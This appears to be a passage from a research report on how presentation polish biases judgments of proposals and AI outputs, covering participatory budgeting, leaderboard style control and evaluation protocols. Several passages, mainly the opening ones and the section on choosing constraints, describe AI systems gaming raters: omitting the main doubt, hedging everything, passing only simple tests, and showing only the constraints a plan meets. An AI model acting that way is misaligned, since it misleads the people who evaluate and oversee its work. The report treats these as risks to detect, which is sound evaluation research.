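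A system could learn this behaviour without anyone intending it. If raters like candour but mark a plan down for each error they find, the highest-scoring plan mentions small doubts and leaves out the large one. The coding model in Wen and colleagues' experiment similarly learned to write programs that passed the simple tests people were likely to run. Copying the look of a draft is even easier. In 2012, people judged 60% of the wobbly shapes made by Boukhelifa and colleagues' program to be hand-drawn, compared with 71% of shapes that were drawn by hand.

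An AI can also easily imitate candor about uncertainty by hedging everything. When AI reviewers criticized the research agents that Kirgis and colleagues studied, the agents mostly added caveats and left the experiments unchanged. If a plan hedges all 20 of its claims, a reviewer with time to check only five still has to choose them at random.

Reviewers can guard against misleading marks by using some of their checks on unmarked claims. If unmarked claims are wrong as often as marked ones, the marks don't help reviewers find errors. Five checks on a single plan are too few to establish this, but an evaluator can do so by pooling results from many plans.

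Developers can also reward accurate confidence directly, wherever somebody eventually finds out which claims were right. A standard method is to penalize a system by the square of the gap between its stated probability and the outcome, which counts as 1 if the claim is right and 0 if it is wrong. Suppose a system is right about 60% of its claims. If it states 90% confidence in each, its average penalty is

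0.6 × (0.9 − 1)² + 0.4 × (0.9 − 0)² = 0.33

If it states 60%, the penalty falls to 0.24, the lowest it can get by giving every claim the same probability. Stating too little confidence also raises the penalty. The method needs execution tests or some other source of answers. Raters' approval can't replace these, because raters may prefer a confident tone.

Marking what hasn't been checked can still lower a good plan's score. A plan that says the turning circle for buses is unchecked may lose to one that overlooks buses entirely, particularly if the judge scores the two side by side. One remedy is to ask every system the same questions, so that leaving out the turning circle counts as a gap too. Another is to separate review from scoring, much as the German architects would have used one drawing for the first draft and another for the final presentation. Reviewers could work on a marked-up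 draft while changes are still easy to make, and judges could then score revised plans that all follow the same format.

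## Does showing costs, limits and alternatives beside a proposal improve judgment?

People who see costs, limits and alternatives reach different decisions, and probably better ones, but researchers have rarely checked those decisions against what would work. In one design experiment, people who saw three versions of a product rated each version lower than people who saw only one did. Critiques help people find errors in AI answers, although a convincing but wrong critique can mislead them.

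A paired constraint is a limit, such as a cost or a clearance, shown next to the claim or image it limits. The city could put three things beside the evening view of the narrowed street: a plan of the corner with the bus's turning circle drawn over it, the construction cost next to the money available, and the same view on a wet winter afternoon. Council members could see from the turning circle that the layout fails, and from the budget whether the city could pay for it. The winter view would only counteract the evening view's idealization, since a street can look bleak in January and still work well.

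A city usually has these facts already, but they may be buried in an appendix. Showing them beside the proposal makes them hard to miss and gives people a basis for comparison. A corner radius of 4 metres means little to most council members, but if they also see that the longest bus needs 10 metres, they can tell the corner is too tight.

### Pictures next to prices

No planning study appears to have shown some people a realistic image alone and others the same image with its limits. *From parking place to public space* (Goetting, Liebe and Becker, 2025) asked 2,798 Germans about ways to convert parking spaces, but varied neither the realism of the pictures nor the cost. The evidence below is therefore indirect.

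The nearest tests are choice experiments, in which people choose between options with different features and prices, and researchers use the choices to estimate how much people would pay for each option. Netusil, Dissanayake and colleagues (2023), in *Does presentation matter?*, ran one on a green roof programme in Portland, Oregon. Respondents who saw high-quality images were willing to pay significantly more than those who only read text. Among people who knew little about green roofs, the amount was more than three times as large.

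Everyone in that survey had to weigh the programme against its price, so a visible cost doesn't cancel the effect of pictures. It may still reduce the effect, but the experiment can't show whether it does because nobody saw the pictures without a price.

In *Visual representations in a choice experiment*, Guilfoos, Trandafir and colleagues (2023) asked people about the future of an ageing dam. Still images raised willingness to pay for every proposed change, while video lowered it for most of them and changed which option people preferred.

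*How Do Visual Representations Influence Survey Responses?* reports a similar experiment on green infrastructure. People who had both images and text were less likely to ignore features of the options, but they gave more weight to features that stood out visually, and their choices were less consistent from one question to the next. If the same happens with street plans, a drawback described in small type beneath an attractive evening view would have little influence. A planner would do better to show the drawback in the picture, for example by drawing the bus on the corner with its back wheels on the pavement.

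### Spending €100 million in Amsterdam

Planners have more experience with another way of showing people limits, Participatory Value Evaluation (PVE). In this method, developed in the Netherlands, citizens choose public projects under a fixed budget and see the expected effects of each one. *Contrasting the recommendations of participatory value evaluation and cost-benefit analysis* (Mouter, Koster and Dekker, 2021) describes a PVE for Amsterdam's regional transport authority in which 2,498 residents took part.

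The researchers and the authority's managers first picked 16 projects, including roads, bus links, cycle paths and traffic lessons for children. Together they would have cost €386.5 million, and the budget was €100 million. For each project, officials estimated the cost, how many travellers would save time and how many minutes they would save, and the changes in deaths, serious injuries, noise and felled trees.

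Participants watched an instruction video and then opened a web page where they could sort the projects by any of these effects. They ticked the ones they wanted, up to the limit. Any money left over would go to the next year's budget, so they could also reject everything. Those who didn't want to choose could hand the decision to an expert. Afterwards, participants explained in writing why they picked each project. About 43% chose three or four projects, the most common numbers.

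Mouter and colleagues then used a statistical model of the choices to rank the projects, and compared this ranking with a standard cost-benefit analysis. Such an analysis converts effects into money, partly based on what people would pay with their own money. This one, for example, valued an hour of travel time at €9.

| Project | Cost (€ million) | Rank in cost-benefit analysis | Rank in PVE |
|---|---|---|---|
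| Motorway flyover | 40 | 1 | 13 |
| Faster road link in Zaandam | 50 | 3 | 15 |
| Car tunnel beside the Vondelpark | 40 | 6 | 1 |
| Pedestrian tunnel in Ilpendam | 3 | 7 | 2 |
| Traffic lessons for children | 50 | 8 | 3 |

The citizens' best portfolio cost €97.5 million and contained the last three projects in the table and a small cycle bridge. Its net value is about €121 million by the cost-benefit figures. The best portfolio in the cost-benefit analysis costs about the same and has a net value of €419 million.

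The two methods measure different things, so that gap doesn't show that the citizens chose badly. Someone may be willing to pay to save ten minutes on their own commute and still think the government should spend its money on preventing deaths. Mouter and colleagues take no position on which method is better. The ranking is also less certain than it looks, because most projects had close to a 50% chance of improving social welfare in the model.

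Participants preferred projects that would prevent more deaths and injuries, but the travel time a project would save had no detectable effect on its appeal. Much of each project's appeal came from considerations outside the table of effects. For instance, 281 people who chose extra traffic police thought enforcing the law was worthwhile in itself.

Some participants also rejected the official figures. Officials had stated that a cycle path along the Amstelveenseweg would not affect safety, yet 23% of the reasons people gave for choosing it concerned safety. These participants may have been mistaken or may have known the road better than the officials. At Ilpendam, locals described pedestrians running through red lights to catch the bus, a danger the authority's policymakers had not known about in detail.

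### Criticisms of the method

A fixed budget keeps the estimated cost of the chosen projects within the limit, but it can't reveal that an estimate is too low or that a tunnel would flood. Mouter and colleagues also had no comparison group that chose without a budget, so the experiment doesn't show how much the limit changed people's choices.

The consultancies Ecorys and Movares assessed PVE for the Dutch infrastructure ministry in *PWE en het MIRT-proces* (Ministerie van Infrastructuur en Waterstaat, 2024). They found that it was useful for reaching a large and varied group of citizens but added nothing on technical questions, and concluded that it cannot replace cost-benefit analysis. Participants don't talk to each other, so nobody has to answer an objection. The consultancies also wanted a second team to reanalyse a consultation's data, and two teams to survey separate halves of a group,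 to see whether the results hold up.

An earlier PVE on flood protection, described on TU Delft's *Long Term Ambition Rivers* page, asked citizens to choose between two options at four places along the river Waal. They could strengthen the dyke or choose a more expensive combination of dyke works and a wider river, which would also benefit nature and recreation. Both options met the flood standard. Engineers had dealt with feasibility beforehand, so citizens didn't have to answer a technical question and only decided whether the extra benefits were worth the money.

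Peeters (2020), in *Studying participant decision-making processes in Participatory Value Evaluation*, asked ten people to think aloud while they chose among six projects in Delft. All ten considered the costs and the budget, which gives some support to showing constraints beside a proposal. But five considered only some of the available information, and three dismissed some projects quickly, apparently on instinct.

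Citizens generally like the method. *Face Validity in Participatory Value Evaluation (PVE)* (Ramadani, 2024) reports average ratings of 7.4 to 7.7 from participants in three Dutch transport consultations, each with about 4,000 respondents. Participants commenting on one of these consultations complained that it was complicated, steered them towards certain answers and left out information. *Participation Builds Trust, Not Framing* (Goes, Thépaut and colleagues, 2026) found that taking part in a PVE on heating policy modestly raised trust in government among about 3,000 people. Neither result shows whether participants chose well, and extra trust would be a drawback if the figures behind the exercise were wrong.

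### One dictionary or two

A budget also forces people to compare. Comparison can change a judgment even without new facts about the option, as Hsee (1996) showed in *The Evaluability Hypothesis*. He asked students to imagine shopping for a second-hand music dictionary. One had 10,000 entries and looked like new, and the other had 20,000 entries and a torn cover. Some students priced only one of them, while others priced both side by side.

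| | 10,000 entries, like new | 20,000 entries, torn cover |
|---|---|---|
| Average price when students saw one dictionary | $24 | $20 |
| Average price when students saw both | $19 | $27 |

Students who saw only one music dictionary gave little weight to its number of entries, because few people know whether 10,000 is a lot. They didn't need a comparison to see that a torn cover was bad. Students who saw both dictionaries could tell that one had twice as many entries as the other, and they gave the torn cover much less weight.

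Hsee calls the two conditions separate and joint evaluation. In the street example, the finish of the picture is like the torn cover, which is easy to judge on its own, and the corner radius is like the number of entries, which is not. A council that sees only the evening view cannot tell whether four metres is enough. A second plan with a wider corner could help, as could a note of the radius the bus needs. The note is safer because the corners in both plans may be too tight.

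Comparing options can make people care too much about small differences they would never notice in use, which Hsee and Zhang later called distinction bias. It can also make differences in polish matter more, as in the experiments with photographs and trivia claims, so comparison should work best when all the options are equally polished.

### Three designs for a thermostat

In *Getting the Right Design and the Design Right* (2006), Tohidi, Buxton and colleagues tested whether seeing alternatives makes people more critical. They drew three touch-screen controls for a home heating and cooling system on index cards. The controls did the same things but used dials, drop-down lists or sliders. Each of 48 students and recent graduates carried out four tasks, such as programming the temperature for a holiday. Thirty-six used only one design, and 12 used all three before rating them.

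| | Dials | Lists | Sliders |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average rating out of ten, one design | 9.1 | 8.8 | 7.9 |
| Average rating out of ten, three designs | 8.1 | 8.4 | 6.9 |
| Negative comments per person, one design | 1.8 | 1.5 | 1.9 |
| Negative comments per person, three designs | 2.5 | 4.1 | 5.1 |

Every design scored lower when people saw it alongside the other two, although the difference for the lists fell just short of statistical significance. Positive comments about each design dropped by more than half. Some of that drop would be expected because people divided the interview among three designs, but negative comments about each design also rose. With only six people per group in the analysis of comments, the rise was significant only for the sliders, the lowest-rated design.

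None of the 36 people who saw a single design rejected it outright, whereas three of the 12 who saw all the designs rejected one. Tohidi and colleagues suggest that people don't want to disappoint the person running the test, and that people shown several designs infer that nobody has settled on a favourite yet. People who saw alternatives did not make more substantial suggestions for improvement.

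These results could mean that comparison helped people notice real faults, or only that it made them harsher. Ratings fell by between 0.4 and 1 point, and the gap between the highest- and lowest-rated designs grew only from 1.2 points to 1.5, so most of the change was a general drop. The researchers had tried to make the designs equally good and had no independent measure of which one worked best. They assumed, plausibly but without testing it, that judgments based on more experience are better. All three designs were also equally rough, so the experiment can't show whether comparison makes people less swayed by polish.

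### Asking how the plan could fail

People judging a proposal can also think of the missing alternative themselves. In *Considering the Opposite* (1984), Lord, Lepper and Preston gave supporters and opponents of the death penalty two studies with conflicting results about whether it deters murder. People normally find the study that agrees with them more convincing and become more certain of their view. Telling participants to be fair and unbiased did not help, but the bias disappeared when the researchers told them to ask at each step whether they would have judged the study the same way if its results had favoured the other side.

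A council member reviewing a street plan could ask, "Would I accept this traffic estimate if it came with a drab drawing?" The experiment suggests that such a question can make people more even-handed, but there was no correct answer to check their conclusions against.

Other experiments used questions with correct answers. Koriat, Lichtenstein and Fischhoff (1980), in *Reasons for Confidence*, found that people's confidence in their answers to general knowledge questions matched their accuracy better when they wrote down a reason they might be wrong. Herzog and Hertwig (2009), in *The Wisdom of Many in One Mind*, asked people to estimate the dates of historical events, think about why their first guess might be off, and guess again. The average of the two guesses was somewhat more accurate than the first. So thinking about why an answer might be wrong can improve accuracy, at least for numerical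 estimates, but the gains were small.

The prompt can backfire if it requires too much. Sanna, Schwarz and Stocker (2002), in *When Debiasing Backfires*, asked people to list ways a past event could have turned out differently. Those who had to list ten found it difficult, and apparently concluded that the actual outcome was inevitable. Asking for one or two good objections may therefore be more useful than a long form.

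The psychologist Gary Klein popularized a version for groups called the premortem, in which team members imagine that their plan has already failed and write down why. In *Evaluating the Effectiveness of the PreMortem Technique on Plan Confidence* (2010), Veinott, Klein and Wiggins had 178 people assess a university's plan for a flu epidemic. The premortem lowered confidence in the plan more than other techniques, such as listing pros and cons. Nobody carried out the plan, so it's unclear whether the lower confidence was more accurate.

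Mitchell, Russo and Pennington (1989) measured how many reasons people produced for an event when they imagined it as certain, but did not check whether the reasons turned out to be right. Their experiment is the source of the 30% figure in advocates' frequent claim that imagining a future event as certain makes people 30% better at identifying the reasons for it.

Lower confidence can still be useful. If 60% of a city's plans succeed and its council is typically 80% sure of them, a prompt that cuts confidence to 60% makes the council better calibrated. But if confidence falls equally for every plan, the council is no better at telling which plans will fail. To do that, someone has to notice the specific problem with a plan, such as a street where the bus would get stuck.

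### Critiques of AI output

An AI system can also write the objections, and researchers have tested this with human judges more than any other remedy in this section. The evidence is direct because people used the critiques to judge AI answers or claims, but most of it concerns errors in code, stories or facts. Nobody appears to have published an experiment in which judges receive a feasibility checklist for AI-generated proposals and the proposals are then carried out.

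In *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs* (2024), McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues at OpenAI trained a model to criticize code written by AI. On code with naturally occurring errors, people preferred its critiques to human ones 63% of the time, and it caught more bugs than paid human reviewers. The model also reported bugs that didn't exist, but people working with it reported fewer of these than the model alone and caught about as many real bugs.

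Counterarguments can help people who lack the facts. In *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (2024), Khan, Hughes and colleagues had two AI models argue for different answers to questions about stories that the human judges couldn't read. The judges picked the right answer 88% of the time, compared with 60% when they had no arguments. In *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (2025), Rahman, Issaka and colleagues tested debate on claims about COVID-19, on which many people already had firm opinions. Judges who heard from two opposing AI advisers were about ten percentage points more accurate than those who heard from one.

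A single persuasive explanation saves time but can mislead people. In *Large Language Models Help Humans Verify Truthfulness* (2023), Si, Goyal and colleagues had 80 crowdworkers check factual claims. People who read an AI explanation were much faster than people who read search results and about as accurate overall, but they tended to believe the explanation when it was wrong. Showing arguments for both sides reduced this problem but did not make people significantly more accurate than search results did.

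Warnings can also make people doubt good answers. Bo, Wan and Anderson (2025), in *To Rely or Not to Rely?*, tested three ways of making 400 people more careful with AI advice, including adding a disclaimer and highlighting uncertain passages. These measures reduced reliance on wrong advice but generally did not help people tell when to rely on the AI. Tohidi and colleagues could not rule out the same result, in which people become more critical without judging better.

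False objections can count against workable proposals. Suppose an AI system drafts 100 street plans, 30 of which are unworkable, and a critic reports a serious flaw in 24 of the unworkable plans and 14 of the 70 workable ones.

| What the council does | Unworkable plans approved | Workable plans rejected | Objections to check |
|---|---|---|---|
| Approves everything | 30 | 0 | 0 |
| Believes every critique | 6 | 14 | 0 |
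| Has an engineer check every critique | 6 | 0 | 38 |

The critic is useful in the last two rows, but more than a third of its objections are false. If they all read equally well, the council can't tell which ones to ignore. With the engineer, the council rejects no workable plans and still has 62 fewer to check than it would without the critic. The engineer can easily check an objection such as "a 12-metre bus will mount the kerb here", but "the scheme lacks a robust mobility strategy" sounds just as serious and contains nothing to measure.

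### Who chooses the constraint

A developer who has to show three constraints will prefer three that the plan meets. The evening view could appear beside accurate figures for the height limit, the lighting standard and the number of new trees, with no mention of buses. That might be worse than showing no constraints, because the council would think somebody had checked the plan. An AI system could learn to do the same if raters reward plans that look well checked, just as it could learn to admit only minor doubts.

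The obvious remedy is for someone other than the proposer to write the list before seeing the proposals. Planners already favour agreeing on viewpoints in advance, for much the same reason. For AI research proposals, the list could include points that reviewers in the Stanford experiment tended to overlook, such as missing baselines and high computing costs. Someone also has to check the values, because a proposer could fill in every item and still give a cost of €4 million for a €9 million street.

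Public authorities also have favourite projects, and in Amsterdam the authority that would build the projects supplied the estimates of their effects. Nouws (2020), in *Finding a balance between meaningful and useful participation by improving information provision*, studied a participatory value evaluation (PVE) about a green area in Rotterdam where the city planned to store rainwater. Officials said they wanted an open dialogue, but they had already decided on the water storage and let residents choose only how to redevelop the area around it. Nouws also compared a more technical version of the survey with one that had more visualizations, and found no difference in how residents allocated their points. The options officials left out probably mattered more than how they illustrated the ones they included.

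A fixed list also leaves out whatever its author didn't know. The residents of Ilpendam knew about people running for the bus, but the authority's policymakers did not. A city could therefore use a standard list, ask an open question of the people who would have to live with the plan, and have a bus driver look at the corner.

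## How can an evaluation separate polish from feasibility?

An evaluator can isolate the effect of polish by showing judges feasible and infeasible proposals, each in a plain and a polished version. AI leaderboards use an easier method. They statistically adjust for features such as length, which has moved some systems up or down by several places. The adjustment can remove the advantage polish gives, but it doesn't help if polish has made judges worse at telling which proposals would work. To address that problem, an evaluator has to change what judges see before they rate the proposals, and carry out some of the proposals.

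### One proposal in four versions

Suppose a city's engineers take a street plan that works and make a copy in which one corner is too tight for buses. An evaluator presents each plan both as a line drawing with short notes and as a glossy report with evening views. The two presentations of each plan contain the same facts, including the corner's radius, and differ only in polish. The table gives invented average ratings out of ten.

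| | Plain | Polished | Effect of polish |
|---|---|---|---|
| Feasible plan | 6.0 | 6.8 | +0.8 |
| Infeasible plan | 4.5 | 6.1 | +1.6 |
| Gap between the plans | 1.5 | 0.7 | −0.8 |

Polish raises scores by 1.2 points on average. It raises the infeasible plan's score twice as much as the feasible plan's, which narrows the gap between them from 1.5 points to 0.7. These judges therefore reward polish and also become worse at telling the two plans apart. If one team submits the feasible plan as a drawing and another submits the infeasible plan as a glossy report, the infeasible plan scores 0.1 points higher.

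The loss of discrimination is much harder to detect than the bonus. With n independent ratings of each version and a standard deviation of s, the average effect of polish has a standard error of s/√n, while the change in the gap has a standard error of 2s/√n. If s is 2 points, an 80% chance of detecting the effect requires about 22 ratings of each version for the 1.2-point bonus and about 200 for the 0.8-point change in the gap. A small experiment could easily detect the bonus but miss the loss of discrimination, which is the more serious problem.

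Each judge should see only one version of a plan, chosen at random, since anyone who saw all four would soon guess the purpose of the experiment. The evaluator also needs many different plans, or the findings may apply only to one street. Judges should rate separately how likely the plan is to work and how much they would like the result.

*Can We Trust the Judges?* (2026) offers a model for making the infeasible versions. A human expert and an automated system each introduced errors into the same answer to produce versions at five levels of correctness. Evaluators then compared the two sets blind and chose which better matched each intended level. An evaluator could introduce flaws of increasing severity into street plans to find out how bad a corner has to be before judges of a glossy report notice it.

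Wu and Aji used a similar design, planting factual errors in some answers and language mistakes in others. But a factual error in an answer is different from a flaw that makes a plan fail.

### Style control in pairwise rankings

Leaderboards can't easily use matched versions, because users vote on whatever answers two systems happen to give. Many use style control instead, which estimates how much of a preference is due to measured style features. In its simplest form,

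log-odds that A beats B = (q_A − q_B) + g × (s_A − s_B)

The log-odds are the logarithm of the ratio of A's chance of winning to its chance of losing. Each q is a system's quality, each s measures the style of that system's answer, such as its length, and g is the weight voters give to style. Apart from the last term, this is the formula developers use to train reward models.

Suppose the two systems are equally good and g, the log-odds added by each extra unit of style, is 0.4. If A's answer has one more unit of style than B's, A wins 1/(1 + e^(−0.4)) = 60% of contests. With two more units, A wins 69%. If B is better by 0.4 log-odds, one extra unit of style gives A an even chance of winning.

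The analyst estimates q and g together from thousands of votes. This works because a system's answers vary in length. If A beats B more often when A's answer is longer, the analysis attributes the difference to length. If A's answers were always longer than B's by the same amount, those votes alone couldn't show whether A won on quality or length.

*Recent advances in the Bradley–Terry Model* (2026), a review of this family of formulas, draws the same distinction between fixed traits of a competitor and conditions that change from one contest to the next. Home advantage in sport is one such condition. A team plays both at home and away, so an analyst can separate its strength from the benefit of playing at home.

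### Chatbot Arena's adjustment, then and now

LMSYS's *Does style matter?* (2024) introduced style control on Chatbot Arena. The analysts measured the length of each answer in tokens, which are words or parts of words, and counted its headers, lists and bold passages. For each feature, they divided the difference between the two answers' values by the sum of those values. Twenty extra tokens therefore count for much more when the answers have 20 and 40 tokens (20/60 = 0.33) than when they have 500 and 520 (20/1,020 = 0.02).

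After the analysts rescaled the features to make them comparable, length had a coefficient of 0.249 and the other features had coefficients between 0.019 and 0.031. If two competitors were otherwise equal, the one with an extra unit of length would win about 56% of the time. When the analysts left length out, the coefficient for lists rose from 0.031 to 0.111, probably because long answers tend to contain more lists.

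The table shows how four models moved in the overall ranking and in the ranking for hard prompts.

| Model | Overall rank, before → after | Rank on hard prompts, before → after |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 6 → 4 | 2 → 1 |
| Claude 3 Opus | 16 → 10 | 14 → 7 |
| GPT-4o mini | 6 → 11 | 4 → 11 |
| Grok-2 mini | 6 → 18 | 5 → 13 |

A version of GPT-4o came first in both rankings. Two small models ranked much lower in the second, which suggests that much of their popularity had come from long, well-formatted answers.

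The result also depends on which features the analyst controls for. When LMSYS controlled only for length, Claude 3 Opus rose from 16th to 14th. It rose to 8th with controls only for formatting, and to 10th with controls for both.

These models are long out of date, but the method is still in use. LMArena's *Does Sentiment Matter Too?*, published under the site's later name, extended the method to include the number of emoji and five levels of sentiment, from very negative to very positive. LMArena (2025) found that the weights voters gave to style were fairly stable in votes from April to July 2025. Arena now publishes its text, vision, search and document leaderboards both with and without style control. In *Chatbot Arena*, the tracking site LLM Reference lists the style-controlled version as the default view of the text leaderboard on 28 October 2026.

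Scale AI's *SEAL Showdown Technical Report* (2025) describes a similar adjustment to a leaderboard built from ordinary conversations. Answers 2,000 tokens shorter than the competing answer won 20% of the time, while those 2,000 tokens longer won 67%. When Scale AI controlled for length, formatting and loading time, Gemini 2.5 Pro fell from first place to fourth and Gemini 2.5 Flash from fifth to eighth.

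### What style control misses and what it removes by mistake

Style control adjusts only for the features that analysts measure. Hosking and colleagues found that a confident tone can make people overlook errors, but counting headers and tokens won't detect it, so any votes gained through tone remain in the estimate of quality. *What Wins a Vote?* (2026), an analysis of a French leaderboard, therefore warns against treating the adjusted score as a measure of skill alone.

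In April 2025 Chatbot Arena's operators announced that Meta had entered a custom version of Llama 4 Maverick optimized for human preference. They said Meta should have made this clearer, and they changed their policies in response (quoted in Willison, 2025). A developer who knows that the leaderboard adjusts for length could tune the model's tone instead.

The opposite error is to remove the effect of style that reflects real quality. Suppose that 0.2 of the estimated 0.4 for g comes from a bias towards long answers, and the other 0.2 comes from the extra text being useful. If systems A and B are equal except that A's answers are one unit longer, A wins 60% of the raw votes. Style control removes the whole 0.4 and ranks the systems as equal, but A should still win 55% of the votes because its extra text is useful.

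Scale AI found that users tended to prefer answers that took longer to load, and suggested that users associate waiting with careful thought. But models that reason at length before answering are slower, and on difficult prompts they did better than the same models without the extra reasoning. When Scale AI controlled for loading time alone, the reasoning version of Claude Opus 4.1 fell from second place to seventh. The control may have removed some of the advantage the model gained from better answers.

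LMSYS acknowledged in 2024 that length and quality may go together, and wanted to run randomized trials. Arena similarly cautions that better answers may also be more positive in sentiment.

Even a perfect measure of style wouldn't restore raters' lost ability to tell feasible plans from infeasible ones. If an analyst subtracted the average bonus of 1.2 points from both polished street plans, the feasible one would score 5.6 and the infeasible one 4.9, still only 0.7 points apart.

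An analyst can learn more by also examining what happened when the system did the work. *DSArena* (2026) ranks AI agents that analyse data, adjusts for each answer's position, and examines how votes relate to features of both the execution and the report. Such data could show whether voters notice a failed calculation behind a tidy chart.

### Rewriting every entry in a common style

Evaluators can also remove differences in style before anyone judges the proposals. The Stanford researchers did this with research ideas, but the AI proposals were still about 30% longer. A common format therefore needs a word limit as well as a template.

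Rewriting can also lose content. *Personalized RewardBench* (Ma, Gao and colleagues, 2026) tested this indirectly. The benchmark contains 2,830 pairs of answers, all written by Gemini 3 Flash. One answer in each pair meets a particular user's criteria and the other deliberately avoids them. The researchers had a different model paraphrase every answer, changing the vocabulary and sentence structure but keeping the meaning, and then checked whether six reward models still chose correctly. The models' accuracy changed by at most 2.1 percentage points, within the margin of error.

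So the paraphrases seem to have kept whatever these reward models relied on. But the reward models were right only 60–68% of the time before the paraphrasing, and might not have detected a missing detail. The paraphrasing also made the two answers in a pair share fewer words. The result is evidence that rewriting can preserve meaning, but it doesn't show that rewriting makes competing answers look alike.

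Rewriting a street plan is probably most likely to alter its caveats and measurements. A rewriter could turn "turning circle not checked" into "the layout accommodates buses", or correct a wrong dimension without noting the change. To test for this, an evaluator can plant known flaws in some proposals, have the system rewrite them, and ask an engineer to look for the flaws. If 17 of 20 are still there, the rewriting has hidden 15% of the flaws judges needed to find.

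A model that produced none of the proposals would be a safer choice of rewriter. An AI system that rewrites its own proposals along with others may change its own the least, which would preserve any advantage their style gave them.

### Can style alone predict the winner?

An evaluator can check for remaining differences in style by training a simple program to pick the winner from style alone. Ma and colleagues built two such programs. One used only the frequencies of 150 function words, such as "the" and "of", which carry almost no information about the topic. The other used the number of tokens and sentences, average sentence length, variety of vocabulary and density of punctuation. They trained both on pairs from 80% of the users and tested them on pairs from the rest.

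The programs picked the answer that met the user's criteria between 61% and 65% of the time, depending on the subject. Ma and colleagues reasonably conclude that style can't reliably identify the right answer, but it did carry some information. Guessing would be right 50% of the time, and with about 570 pairs in the test sets, the difference is too large to be luck. A few of the reward models scored lower than these programs, although the programs had the advantage of training on the benchmark.

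Good proposals may differ in style from bad ones, so a result of 65% doesn't by itself show that judges are biased. An evaluator of AI proposals should therefore run the test twice, once to predict which proposals the judges choose and once to predict which ones work. If style predicts 65% of the choices but only 50% of the outcomes, judges are probably rewarding something unrelated to feasibility. If it predicts both equally well, polish may be a reliable sign of care.

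### A proposed protocol

The protocol proposed below combines these methods with remedies from earlier sections. Nobody appears to have tested it as a whole.

1. Someone other than the proposer puts every proposal into the same plain format, with a word limit and the same list of constraints.
2. Judges estimate from this version how likely each proposal is to work.
3. The evaluator records the estimates.
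4. Judges see the full presentation and rate how much they want the result. They can also revise their estimate of feasibility if they give a reason.
5. Judges compare the proposal with alternatives at the same level of polish.
6. The evaluator carries out a random sample of the proposals, including rejected ones.

In the next table, direct support means that researchers tested the step on AI output and found that it corrected or improved people's judgments. Indirect support means that they studied a related task or measured something else.

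| Step | Support | Main evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Common plain format | Indirect | Paraphrasing hardly changed reward models' accuracy |
| Feasibility first, from the plain version | Indirect | People checked facts best when they saw evidence without an AI verdict |
| Recording the estimate | Absent | None |
| Full presentation afterwards | Absent | None |
| Comparing alternatives | Indirect | People criticized thermostat designs more when they saw three |
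| Carrying out a sample | Direct | AI research ideas lost their lead over human ones |

The evidence for the second step comes from *Human-AI Complementarity* (2025), in which people rated whether sentences were factual, with different kinds of AI help. On 280 examples, search results and evidence raised their accuracy to 73.3%, significantly higher than without help. Adding the AI's reasoning, verdict or stated confidence did not significantly improve accuracy over working alone, perhaps because these helped when the AI was right and misled people when it was wrong. This supports giving judges the facts before any argument for the plan, but the experiment did not vary polish or the order in which people saw information.

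Recording a judge's first estimate is useful even without an experiment to support the practice. If a judge gives a plan a 40% chance of working after seeing a plain drawing and 60% after seeing a realistic evening view, but can't name a new fact, the extra 20 points are probably due to polish. The increase may be justified if the view shows something the drawing didn't, such as a drainage channel. Keeping both estimates lets the evaluator check later which was closer to the truth.

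A judge who has just called a plan unworkable may find it hard to rate its appeal fairly. The evaluator could avoid this by having separate groups judge feasibility and appeal, but would need to recruit more people.

The sample has to include rejected proposals, because otherwise nobody learns what the judges missed. Suppose judges approve 60 of 200 proposals, and the evaluator carries out ten approved and ten rejected ones, chosen at random. Seven of the approved proposals work, and so do three of the rejected ones. The estimated totals are

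approved proposals that work = 60 × 7/10 = 42

rejected proposals that work = 140 × 3/10 = 42

The judges seem to have turned down half of the workable proposals. An evaluator who ran only the approved ones would have seen a 70% success rate and missed this. The estimate is rough, however, because three successes in ten trials are compatible with a true rate anywhere from about 10% to 60%.

### Cost

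Carrying out proposals can take far longer than judging them. Suppose two judges each spend 15 minutes on the plain version of a proposal and five minutes on the full presentation. Judging 200 proposals this way takes about 133 hours. Carrying out 20 research ideas at 103 hours each, the average in the Stanford test, takes another 2,060 hours, or 94% of the total. If each proposal is a program that somebody can test in ten minutes, 20 trials take just over three hours.

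When proposals are easy to execute, an evaluator should test every one and use judges only for questions that a test can't answer. For streets and long research projects, a partial test may give most of the benefit. Simulating a bus turning at the tightest corner costs much less than building the street, though it doesn't test drainage.

AI judges would reduce the cost of the earlier steps, but *Style Outweighs Substance* reports that AI judges' preferences did not correlate with more concrete measures of performance. An evaluator could check an AI judge against the executed sample before trusting it with the remaining proposals.

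### When appearance is part of the quality

Appearance is part of what people want from a website, a set of slides or a public square. Arena's leaderboard data include no style-controlled rankings for web development, images or video. Adjusting for appearance in an image contest would remove much of what voters were supposed to judge.

For these outputs, it is better to ask about function and appearance separately. *ACE* (2026), which presents a system for editing slides, did this with 26 raters who made 935 blind comparisons. They rated how well each edit followed the instructions and how good it looked, and chose which they preferred overall. One comparison tested the system with and without the ability to check and correct its own edits. Excluding ties, raters preferred the corrected slides 81% of the time.

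The system's checks covered only the instructions, but raters also preferred the corrected slides for their visual quality. Following the instructions may have improved the slides' appearance, or raters may have let their opinion of one quality affect the other. Asking about each quality separately therefore doesn't guarantee that raters will judge them independently. With a website, the evaluator can use a program to click every button and then ask people only about the design.

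A city could reject any plan that fails the bus test or exceeds the budget, then let residents choose among the rest by appearance. Combining the answers into a single weighted score would work poorly, because a high score for beauty could offset a street that buses can't use.
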